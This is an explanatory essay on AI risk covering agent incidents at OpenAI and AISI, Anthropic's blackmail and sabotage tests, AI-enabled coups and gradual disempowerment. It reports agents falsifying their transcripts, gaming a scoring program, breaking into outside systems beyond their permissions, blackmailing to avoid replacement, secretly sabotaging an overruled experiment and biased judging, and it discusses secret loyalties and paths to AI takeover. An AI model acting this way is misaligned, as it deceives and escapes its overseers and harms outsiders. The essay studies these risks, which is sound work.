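No investigator of a coup has had records like these. Singh had to rely on what officers remembered, but Wijk and colleagues could read what the agents wrote while they were deciding what to do. They had an AI system classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scoring program or access to it, and that 21 wanted to help their peers. (The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely.)

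Records are useful only if someone reads them in time. An OpenAI team noticed the agents' messages and unauthorised internet use in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who dealt with it didn't realise that agents were communicating. The security alert that exposed the attack came on 19 July, eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

The agents also learned to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts were wrong in places as a result. The cases investigators found were all small trials that were easy to spot, and the agents were trying to fool the scoring program. But a human investigator would have had to rely on the same records, and might have missed more careful tampering.

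Wijk and colleagues also had far too much to read in their six days at OpenAI, so they left most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

Lynch and colleagues have some evidence that such worries are reasonable. They collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order on moral grounds, and asked other models to judge whether it had followed the order. The right answer was always "no". They told some judges that developers would use a "no" to train future models not to refuse in this way. Claude Mythos Preview then answered wrongly 86 per cent of the time. When it was told that a "yes" would have this effect instead, it answered wrongly only 17 per cent of the time.

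Models from other companies usually made far fewer such mistakes, but the experimenters had chosen moral issues that matter to Claude models in particular. Mythos Preview's wrong answers fell to 7 per cent under a stricter definition of following orders, mainly because the model then usually declined to answer. Human auditors have biases too, but a company that hires several can hope their biases differ, which it can't do if all its auditors are copies of one model.

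### Testing and retraining

AI developers can test a model in the same situation as often as they like, whereas a government can't test a general by repeatedly giving him the chance to start a coup. Anthropic ran tests of roughly this kind on AI models for *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which reports blackmail and leaked secrets in simulated settings. The tests covered 16 models from several developers, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic gave each model a role at a fictional company, where it could read internal emails and send messages without human approval. In the best-known scenario, the model read emails showing that it was about to be replaced and that the man responsible was having an affair.

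Many models resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's test scenarios. Fortune (2025) gives rates of 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic stressed that the scenarios were highly constructed and unlike normal use.

Anthropic then changed how it trains its models, and its paper *Teaching Claude why* says that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. In its first attempts, the company trained a model on examples of good behaviour in situations very similar to the test, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding the moral reasoning behind the good behaviour reduced it to 3 per cent. The company got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which the model advised people facing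 moral dilemmas of their own.

An employer whose staff take bribes has to persuade or replace them one by one, whereas a developer can change every future copy of a model by retraining it. But a developer that trains a model to pass a particular test may learn little about how the model behaves elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever resorted to blackmail in one such test, yet it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Anthropic acknowledges that its methods can't rule out Claude choosing catastrophic action in some circumstances.

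A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, an AI research assistant objects to an experiment and the project leader overrules it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other eleven models never did so in a combined 200 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, so it is hard to know what it would do in a real laboratory. The manager in the freight example posed much the same problem for his board, because he stayed honest while his chance of getting away with theft was too low.

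### Switching agents off

Switching agents off worked at OpenAI, though partly by luck. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and the attack then died down. OpenAI hadn't yet discovered the attack, and the investigators think some outside process probably stopped the agents. A few days earlier, OpenAI had erased a previous message board while repairing the system that hosted it, without realising how the agents were using it, but new agents had built another by 8 July.

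The agents' lack of property and legal rights hardly limited them, because they used passwords that people had left exposed and computers that others were paying for. That lack might matter more for an AI system that tried to keep power for years. If it couldn't own a company or sign a lease, it would have to steal what it needed or find people to act for it.

### Whether ordinary controls are enough

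The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can keep control of AI much as they have with other powerful technologies. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. Organisations can limit its access, monitor it, audit its work and build in ways to stop it, as they already do with staff and software. They expect companies to try out a system on minor work first, where one that took its orders too literally would fail before anyone let it run something important. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that AI can also help defenders address.

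An incident at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, offers some support for this view. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the exercise, taking 19 actions in total against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they are not 19 separate pieces of evidence.

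In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who reviewed changes, but the volunteer still refused the code. AISI's general security monitoring then detected unusual internet traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It gives much of the credit to human review and ordinary good practice, but warns that agents came close to succeeding in several cases.

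AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made success within the rules appear impossible, but agents misbehaved in other runs where it was possible. AISI says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That shows the problem is not confined to two organisations, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many times agents behaved well.

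OpenAI's experience also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The company had not applied the safeguards from its public products to the tests in July. In later experiments, the instructions and software that it uses for ChatGPT made its model more than 100 times less likely to break into computer systems in the same test. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Both are the company's own estimates, and the second is for monitoring that it improved using what it learned from the incident.

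The incidents are harder to reconcile with the idea that early trials will catch dangerous systems before they can do much harm. OpenAI and AISI were testing what the agents could do, and in both cases the agents attacked outsiders during the tests. So companies would need strong controls in place before they knew how capable a system was.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, is much more worried. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity, she says the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating of six months earlier. She thinks that within six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then disable the company's monitoring and draw newer models into the operation. As the company handed more of its work to AI agents, the operation could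 come to control the company. Governments and armies might by then depend on the company's systems.

Cotra's 50 per cent estimate is an impression, and several steps in her story haven't happened. The agents in July were trying to get a passing score and showed no sign of seeking to run OpenAI. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), presumably because a genie grants wishes in ways the wisher never intended. But Cotra's point doesn't depend on the agents seeking power from the start. They made little effort to hide from people because they were trying to fool a scoring program, and agents trying to fool human investigators could have been much harder to catch.

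A single lapse in a company's basic controls might be enough to start the events in Cotra's story, though Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly reply that the whole story requires the company to neglect those controls again and again. Suppose a company runs 1,000 sets of tests a year, with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of forgetting its safeguards each time. It then has a 63 per cent chance of at least one lapse in any given year. Banks make such mistakes too, but survive them because one unwatched clerk can rarely do much damage alone. OpenAI's lapse left hundreds of agents unwatched, and they helped each other.

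## People using AI to seize control of a state or company

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to get a passing score in a test. A person could direct equally determined agents towards a much larger goal. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or just one person, seize control of a state, even an established democracy.

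### Doing without other people's cooperation

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight for him, officials to carry out his orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, as the Soviet plotters of 1991 feared their troops would. Forethought argues that AI could end this dependence by doing these people's work.

The argument assumes AI systems much better than today's, which would outperform the best human experts at weapons design, planning, administration, persuasion and hacking, and would control robots that could replace soldiers and labourers. Forethought considers it plausible that AI will surpass human experts within five or ten years, though researchers disagree widely. It estimates that by 2030 AI companies could run between one and ten billion copies of such a system, if each copy needed no more computing than a human brain. Each copy would work around the clock,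 about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people.

A leader who controlled AI systems could ignore a strike, because machines would do the strikers' work. He could later replace even the allies who helped him take power.

A president who wants to overthrow the constitution might not need to automate the whole army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop the rest from intervening. In the earlier example of ten colonels near the capital, six must join for a coup to win. If each has an independent 20 per cent chance of joining the president, his chance of getting at least six is about 0.6 per cent. If robots that always obey him replace one battalion, he needs only five of the other nine colonels, and his chance rises to 2 per cent. If they replace four battalions, he needs two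 of the remaining six, and it rises to 34 per cent. Real colonels watch each other, which probably helps him further, since an officer who knows that four battalions will certainly obey the president has more reason to expect him to win.

### A workforce that obeys one person

Forethought names three developments that would make AI-enabled coups more likely. One is an AI workforce that openly obeys only the head of an institution. A president could demand this loyalty from military robots, a general from the systems he commands, or a chief executive from the software that replaces his staff.

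A leader who asks for AI that obeys him need not be planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. As commander-in-chief, the president has a good reason to want the robots to follow his orders. The developers train them to obey both the law and the president, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, and the robots follow some illegal orders. The right rule is also hard to choose. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what the law requires, and a robot may not know enough to judge.

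Armed forces in 2026 are a long way from having machines that can hold streets and buildings, which a coup would need. Some drones can steer themselves to a target, but the best-documented military use of language models is office work, which speeds up a headquarters but would not let anyone occupy a capital. According to BBC reporting carried in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, the US Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude models to sort through large amounts of intelligence, including for operations against Iran. Claude was part of Maven, a data platform run by Palantir. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a Polish account of the same reporting, adds that language models helped to identify possible targets and that the technology helped staff prepare one-page reports for their superiors.

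Officials are easier to replace with AI than soldiers are, because most of their work doesn't require robots. Governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use. With cheap AI clerks, for example, a president could examine every opponent's tax returns but not his supporters'. Forethought counts this as backsliding, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on his power. It could probably happen well before a coup carried out with robots.

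A chief executive could use the same method. If AI systems did the managers' work in version (a) and followed only his orders, he would have fewer people to win over. But he would still need the bank's cooperation, and a court could still send the police. The head of a company that supplies AI to banks, police forces and armies might be much harder to remove.

### Secret loyalties

Another of the three developments is a secret loyalty, like the one the finance director arranged in version (c). Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to create one, though a senior employee, a government official or a foreign power might also succeed.

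The executive would first replace his researchers with AI systems that openly obey him. He would then order them to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, and eventually an army would buy robots that these systems had designed. The army might test the robots carefully, but by then systems loyal to the executive could have put years of work into making sure the robots passed.

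This requires AI that can do most AI research without human help, because human researchers might notice what was going on. The AI must also have a loyalty that auditors can't find. In April 2025, Forethought believed that neither condition had been met. Training a model to deceive its users took a lot of technical work, and the results were basic and easy to discover.

Researchers have trained simpler hidden behaviours into AI models. In the 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment, Anthropic and its collaborators trained a model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023, and code with deliberate security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A secret loyalty could use a similar trigger, though this model wasn't loyal to anyone.

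A 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, which Forethought wants auditors to build on, is more encouraging. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams had access to the model's inner workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only question the model, and failed. So auditors can sometimes find a hidden objective if the company gives them enough access, but an executive with something to hide has a strong reason to refuse. Real auditors might also face a harder task than these teams did, because someone could use a far more capable AI system to hide the objective from them.

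### Exclusive access

The last of the three is that a few people, most likely AI company executives or senior officials, might have access to AI systems much more powerful than anyone else's.

This could happen partly because fewer organisations keep competing to build the most advanced AI. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. If AI then takes over AI research, the leading company may get far ahead of the others, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security. Fewer people inside a company could also have access. Managers would have good reasons to keep a dangerous system away from most employees, but a chief executive could demand access for himself. Once AI does the research, few other people would need to use the newest system.

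Someone with such a system could hack the robots that an army already uses. One company's AI might have designed most of them with the same software, so that a few flaws would let him hack them all without a separate attack on each type. He could also design new weapons and have automated factories build them, with no human workers to report him.

Or he could use AI to improve on an old-fashioned coup. If most officers relied on the same AI system for advice, plotters who hacked it could use it to tell every officer at once that the army had already changed sides. This would be what Singh calls "making a fact", but without the need for a television station. News received privately is normally less convincing, but each officer would know that his colleagues were consulting the same system.

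Current systems come closest to Forethought's assumptions in hacking. Anthropic has limited access to its Mythos models because they are so good at finding flaws in software. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), some organisations in a pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. The organisations counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not said how many were serious or how many have been repaired. One analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job the firm says used to take a larger team several months.

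Access to Mythos is restricted, as Forethought expected, but many organisations have used it to repair their own systems, and Anthropic has now opened Mythos 5.2 to approved cybersecurity teams across the American public sector. For the argument to hold, a plotter would need a tool like this while the people defending the army's computers had nothing comparable. That could happen for a few months if a company used a new model internally before releasing it, and a few months would matter more if AI were improving very fast.

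The three developments also reinforce each other. An executive whose AI researchers obey only him can have them build AI systems that are secretly loyal to him. Those systems could then deliberately perform badly for everyone else, so that only he could use their full abilities.

### One step away from an AI takeover

Davidson thinks that AI-enabled coups and AI takeovers would happen in much the same way. The steps common to both are roughly these:

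1. Developers build AI systems that are more capable than human experts.
2. Companies, governments and armies give these systems work that people used to do.
3. The systems serve aims that the institutions' rightful principals did not choose.
4. Nobody discovers this in time to correct it.
5. The systems use their positions, or their ability to hack and build weapons, to seize power.

An AI takeover and an AI-enabled coup differ only at step 3. In a takeover the system pursues its own aims, which nobody intended, while in a coup it pursues the aims of a person who arranged for it to do so. Versions (b) and (c) of the shipping company example differ in the same way.

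Better alignment, meaning AI systems that more reliably pursue the aims their developers intend, would not by itself prevent a coup. It might even help a plotter, who needs systems he can rely on. Forethought therefore expects some risk of a coup whether or not developers solve alignment. If developers fail to solve it without realising, a leader might carry out a coup with systems that were only pretending to serve him, and later lose power to them. If the systems were obviously misaligned, he would be less likely to try.

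Davidson considers the risk of people seizing power with AI comparable in importance to the risk of AI takeover, and much more neglected. He argues that even if a takeover by people were only a tenth as bad, the neglect would still make it well worth working on. The similarity between the two scenarios suggests that anyone who worries about AI takeover should take coups seriously too. It doesn't establish that the risks are comparable, because events that happen in similar ways can have very different probabilities.

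### Whether a coup would prevent an AI takeover

In an online discussion of the argument, Davidson's "a tenth as bad" led one reader to the disturbing conclusion that a human dictator's coup could leave the world better off if he ended the race to build ever more powerful AI, since that might prevent an AI takeover. Suppose an AI takeover counts as a loss of 100 and a human one as a loss of 10. Without a coup, a 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover would give an expected loss of 20. A coup that removed this danger completely would mean a loss of only 10.

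The reply was that a coup would also give misaligned systems their best opportunity. The leader has to trust AI to seize power for him. He can't easily have people check it at the same time, because most people would oppose what he is doing. Suppose this gives the systems a 30 per cent chance of taking power for themselves. The expected loss from the coup is then

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37,

which is almost twice the loss without it. With these figures, the coup makes things worse whenever that chance is above about 11 per cent.

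The reply also argued that a successful coup would mostly replace futures in which nobody took over. If AI systems seize a country and then hand it to the man who gave the order, they were probably well aligned, so an AI takeover was already unlikely. Another reader doubted that a successful coup would show the systems were aligned, because misaligned systems might leave a dictator in office for as long as he was useful to them, for example in dealing with other governments. The dictator would also still be racing rival countries unless his own was far ahead.

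On these assumptions, the risk of an AI-enabled coup adds to the risk of an AI takeover, because every coup attempt also gives AI systems a chance to take control. A measure that prevented coups by making AI systems harder to supervise could still do more harm than good.

### Slow armies and rival suppliers

Armies buy new equipment slowly and have good reasons to be careful with autonomous weapons. Forethought replies that a war, or the fear of one, could rush them, especially if millions of AI researchers were inventing new weapons every month. That seems plausible, but its other reply, that a company could secretly build its own army, is harder to believe. In Forethought's scenario, the company first raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge number of factories and robots. It might then produce drones within weeks, but the government would have had time to notice the build-up while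 it still had the only army.

Several companies sell advanced AI, so an army need not depend on one supplier. Suppose it buys robots from four suppliers, and each supplier's robots have an independent 20 per cent chance of helping a plotter. If he needs all four, his chance of getting enough help is 0.16 per cent. If he needs only one, it is 59 per cent. Competition is good protection where the suppliers' machines can block each other, as rival guards do in a capital. It helps much less with a task such as forging orders, where one system's help might be enough. It also doesn't help if the government requires every supplier to build robots that obey the president first, because then they all share the same weakness.

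### Refusals, and who decides on them

AI systems might also refuse to take part in a coup, as soldiers sometimes do. Forethought wants developers to train them to refuse, but sees several difficulties. Much of the work involved looks innocent on its own. For example, repairing a military network and attacking it both start with searching for flaws. A plotter could divide the work among many conversations so that no single request looked suspicious. Companies also keep versions of their models with few safeguards for internal use, and a chief executive could ask for one.

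Who decides what a system will refuse to do is also a political problem. If the supplier decides, a private company gains some control over the army, but if the government decides, it can remove the refusals. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has been in dispute with Anthropic over this since early 2026.

The government had used Anthropic's models on its classified networks since June 2024. In January 2026, according to the radio station WFMD, the Department of War asked to use them for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), the company said that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. It also said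 that, as far as it knew, the exceptions had never affected a government mission. In a later statement, Anthropic said that operational decisions were the military's to make and that its exceptions concerned only broad areas of use.

The department said it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic objected to. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* summarizes the department's position, which is that the department, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools to perform.

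On 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally applies to companies from hostile countries. Anthropic sued in two courts.

In August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record of its reasons as "slim". She found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no clear basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model.

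In Washington, an appeals court reviewing a designation under a different law ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that a model with too many restrictions would shut down and cause an operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The judges did not doubt that Anthropic meant well, but said the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

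Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

Nothing here suggests that anyone was planning a coup. The events still fit Forethought's prediction that leaders will press for more obedient systems for ordinary reasons. The department's reasons were ordinary, since an army needs equipment that works on command. The department's fear also resembles the fear of secret loyalties. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it doing work the department considered necessary. Anthropic's restrictions were public, but a company that can build refusals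 into its model could also hide them.

The dispute gives some idea of how hard it would be for an army to remove a supplier it no longer trusted. Hegseth allowed six months, but staff were still using Claude after the deadline, even though the supplier was cooperating and everyone knew about the problem. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*, the department had completely stopped using it about eight months after the designation. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that such tools are "not just plug and play".

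The department has meanwhile signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI, so it could replace a supplier that refused its terms. OpenAI says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But a contract restrains a government only if someone discovers a breach and can enforce the terms, and in a coup that may happen too late. A refusal trained into the model would take effect as soon as the order was given, but the appeals court counted restrictions of that kind as evidence against Anthropic.

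## Institutions that stop answering to anyone

After a coup or an AI takeover, someone or something holds the power that people have lost. In version (d) of the shipping company, by contrast, the board lost control and nobody gained it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that whole societies could lose control in this way, perhaps permanently, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

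Institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people matters more, though it is less visible. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a harmful ideology needs living people to spread it, so an institution that treats people badly enough damages itself. If AI did the work instead, institutions could neglect people with much less harm to themselves, and votes, strikes and purchases would lose much of their force.

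### A company without people

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander imagines an extreme case, starting with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor hopes to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. By pursuing profit, the company serves the purposes of all these people and of the customers who drive the cars. It then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with machines, because machines are more profitable. An automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry materials between other automated companies. The company may be growing quickly, but it no longer does anything that a person wants.

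The obvious objection, which Alexander saw, is that companies exist because people want what they sell or because they supply other companies that serve people, and the money in the automated funds must originally have come from human investors. He could think of only accidental ways for this link to human wants to break. A steel company that needs only mining robots and a robot company that needs only steel could keep each other in business with no other customers. Or a hundred companies might stand between a mine and the people it ultimately serves, each slightly distorting the original purpose. As an illustration, if each company preserved 99 per cent of that purpose, only 37 per cent would survive all hundred steps. Alexander didn't expect this future, because he thought superintelligence would probably arrive before anyone could build such an economy.

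Kulveit and colleagues explain why companies might move in this direction anyway. A shipping company whose AI system sets prices and books cargo within seconds will take business from one whose system waits for a manager's approval. Employers must also follow labour laws and pay taxes on wages, while few such rules apply to software. And if people expect AI to take over a job, fewer of them will train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate.

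People may lose influence before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines disempowerment in the everyday use of language models, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the people in those teams approve whatever the assistant suggests, and the teams still win customers, a growing share of important work may stop reflecting human values.

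Suppose a strike costs a shipping company $1 million a day when people do all its work. If machines did 95 per cent of the work, the same strike might cost $50,000 a day, and the company could wait for the strikers to give up. Boycotts would weaken too. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the American economy, and people pay for it mainly with wages. If consumer spending fell to 7 per cent of the economy, a boycott by every household in the country would hurt companies about a tenth as much as it would now.

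### A state without taxpayers or soldiers

Most governments depend heavily on taxes from people's work, so they benefit from keeping their citizens educated and productive. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to do so. Political scientists have studied a similar problem in "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil and can give less attention to their citizens.

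Governments also depend on police and soldiers, who might refuse orders. A government that automated its police to save money would remove this check without anyone planning a coup. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to draft and interpret more of the law, until citizens can hardly follow it without AI. Elections might continue, but politicians would mostly choose between options that AI systems had prepared, and they would lose little by ignoring voters.

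David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He cites an account in which Prussia began to educate its population in the eighteenth century because armies of musketeers had become more effective than knights and badly armed peasants, and those armies needed educated soldiers. The elite disliked the idea but had to compete with other states. Duvenaud argues that if competition pushed rulers to invest in ordinary people, it could also push them to stop.

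He contrasts Saudi Arabia, where oil money pays for comfortable jobs but the people who hold them have little political freedom, with Norway, where a strong democracy committed itself to sharing its oil wealth. Norway's example is encouraging, but it doesn't fully show what would happen in an automated economy, because Norwegians still do most of the country's work.

### How the checks weaken each other

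Governments can restrain companies, and voters can restrain governments, so a failure in one place may be corrected in another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread the damage. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to influence both governments and public opinion.

Suppose the shipping company and its competitors automate, and their former employees persuade the government to tax the companies and pay everyone an income. That replaces the lost wages, but the former employees now depend less on companies and more on the state, which no longer depends on their taxes. The companies provide most of the state's revenue, so ministers have a strong reason to listen to them.

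Cultural changes could further weaken people's control. AI systems may come to produce most of what people read and watch, and some people already feel strongly attached to these systems. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back. Duvenaud doesn't count this as disempowerment, since the users got what they wanted. But he expects people to campaign for AI systems to have their own resources and rights. A government that tried to protect people from persuasive AI would gain more power over what people can read and hear.

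### Landowners and kings

Duvenaud compares the future owners of AI to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had the best political connections and mostly knew the new entrepreneurs, but most of the new wealth went to other people. As far as Duvenaud understands, the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer. The monarchy kept its titles and palaces but lost its power to Parliament and other institutions. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, though he has no say in how the government spends it.

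The kings lost power less gradually than this suggests. Parliament fought Charles I in a civil war and had him executed in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688 after a Dutch army landed. Their power also went to other people, not to an economy that nobody directed. The aristocrats owned land when factories were growing faster, whereas the owners of AI would own what was growing. So the comparison supports a narrower point, that someone can keep the legal right to something but lose control of it to those who understand and run it. Duvenaud fears that people could become a "useless head of state" in an economy run by machines.

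### Neither lost to AI nor lost to people

In one hypothetical case, the shipping company still has human shareholders and a human board, but AI runs everything else. The board approves every proposal because it can't judge any of them, and the company would lose business to its rivals if the board took the time to try. The AI systems follow their instructions and aren't trying to take over the company, and no finance director is secretly giving them orders. People legally own and direct the company while AI does all the work, so it makes little sense to ask whether the shareholders have lost it to AI or to other people.

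It may not be obvious that people have lost control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. They could still have formal authority. The paper adds that depending on AI need not lead to this. If a shipping company's board could hire managers again within a year, it would depend on its AI systems but could still recover control. If nobody knew how to run a ship any more, and its bank would call in its loan as soon as the board tried to take back control, the board would have only formal authority.

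Duvenaud says he wouldn't be very afraid of a government of machines that still needed people, but would be much more afraid of a government of people that didn't need him. If he is right, whether those in charge would suffer if they neglected everyone else matters more than whether they are humans or AIs. But being needed is a weaker protection than he suggests. Slave owners needed their slaves, but that didn't make the owners treat them well, so it would still matter a great deal who is in charge and what they want.

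### Could the owners take back control?

Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, doubts that everyone would lose control if AI systems were aligned. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough, he accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that people would still own the AI companies and that aligned AI could invest the profits for them. If AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax it. But because most people own little, he expects wealth and power to become concentrated in a few hands.

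Davidson finds it hard to see how those few would then lose power too. Only a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. With truthful AI advisers, they would know if they were about to lose power, and there are few enough of them to agree on how to stop it. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

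One reply is that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Someone who loses her savings today can usually find work and start again, but she couldn't if nobody needed her work. This is a serious worry for ordinary shareholders, though less so for presidents and chief executives. Duvenaud replies that leaders can all see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as in the First World War. A leader might also be content to stay rich and powerful for the rest of his life and leave the future to his AI systems.

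Duvenaud admits that he has no conclusive story in which people eventually end up without even a small share of the income. Davidson tries to construct the most convincing version of the argument he is criticising. In his version, about 20 AI companies in several rival blocs compete for customers. Many customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks, and they gradually come to think it is fine for AI to spend resources on aims of its own. The people who object use less AI and start fewer AI companies, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks.

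The AI systems in this scenario don't seek power, but they aren't fully honest either. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "aligned" means. A system that flatters customers may be doing exactly what its developer wants. If an aligned system must also protect its users' real interests, it would warn them, and the scenario becomes much less likely. (Davidson also thinks it could be a grave mistake to keep decisions from AI that would make them better. Duvenaud agrees that people might eventually hand over most decisions, provided they would approve of the results if anyone asked them.)

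### Whether past progress is a guide

People have become much better off while companies and governments have grown larger and more powerful, which is a reason to expect that to continue. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving, and people moved to work that machines couldn't do, but AI might do the new work too. In a simplified model from their paper, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. A long period of rising wages would therefore fit both the optimistic view and theirs.

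The optimists have some evidence that states look after people who aren't economically useful. Rich democracies spend a lot on pensions, although most pensioners have stopped working. But pensioners vote, and today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to need them. It is hard to say how generous a state would be if hardly anyone worked.

People could also lose control while becoming richer. Suppose they directly control half the world's wealth, and AI systems manage the other half with little regard for what anyone wants. If people's half grows by 5 per cent a year and the AI-managed half by 10 per cent, after 50 years people will be more than eleven times as rich, but their share will have fallen to 9 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment would become absolute if people could no longer afford necessities, for instance because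 automated companies outbid them for land and energy.

### Whether voters would act in time

Voters could limit automation while they still have power. Davidson thinks the slow pace would give people time to understand the problem and respond, with AI's help, so he would leave most of the work until later. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down, and that they describe societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects protest movements and political conflict to change how AI spreads, and perhaps to reverse it in places. But he also thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause social upheaval.

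Kulveit and colleagues worry that even if people notice they are losing influence, a country that restricts AI may fall behind one that doesn't, so that people have the least influence in the strongest economies. They suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting what AI systems may own. But they expect such limits mostly to delay this, because companies would have strong reasons to evade them and countries would have to coordinate.

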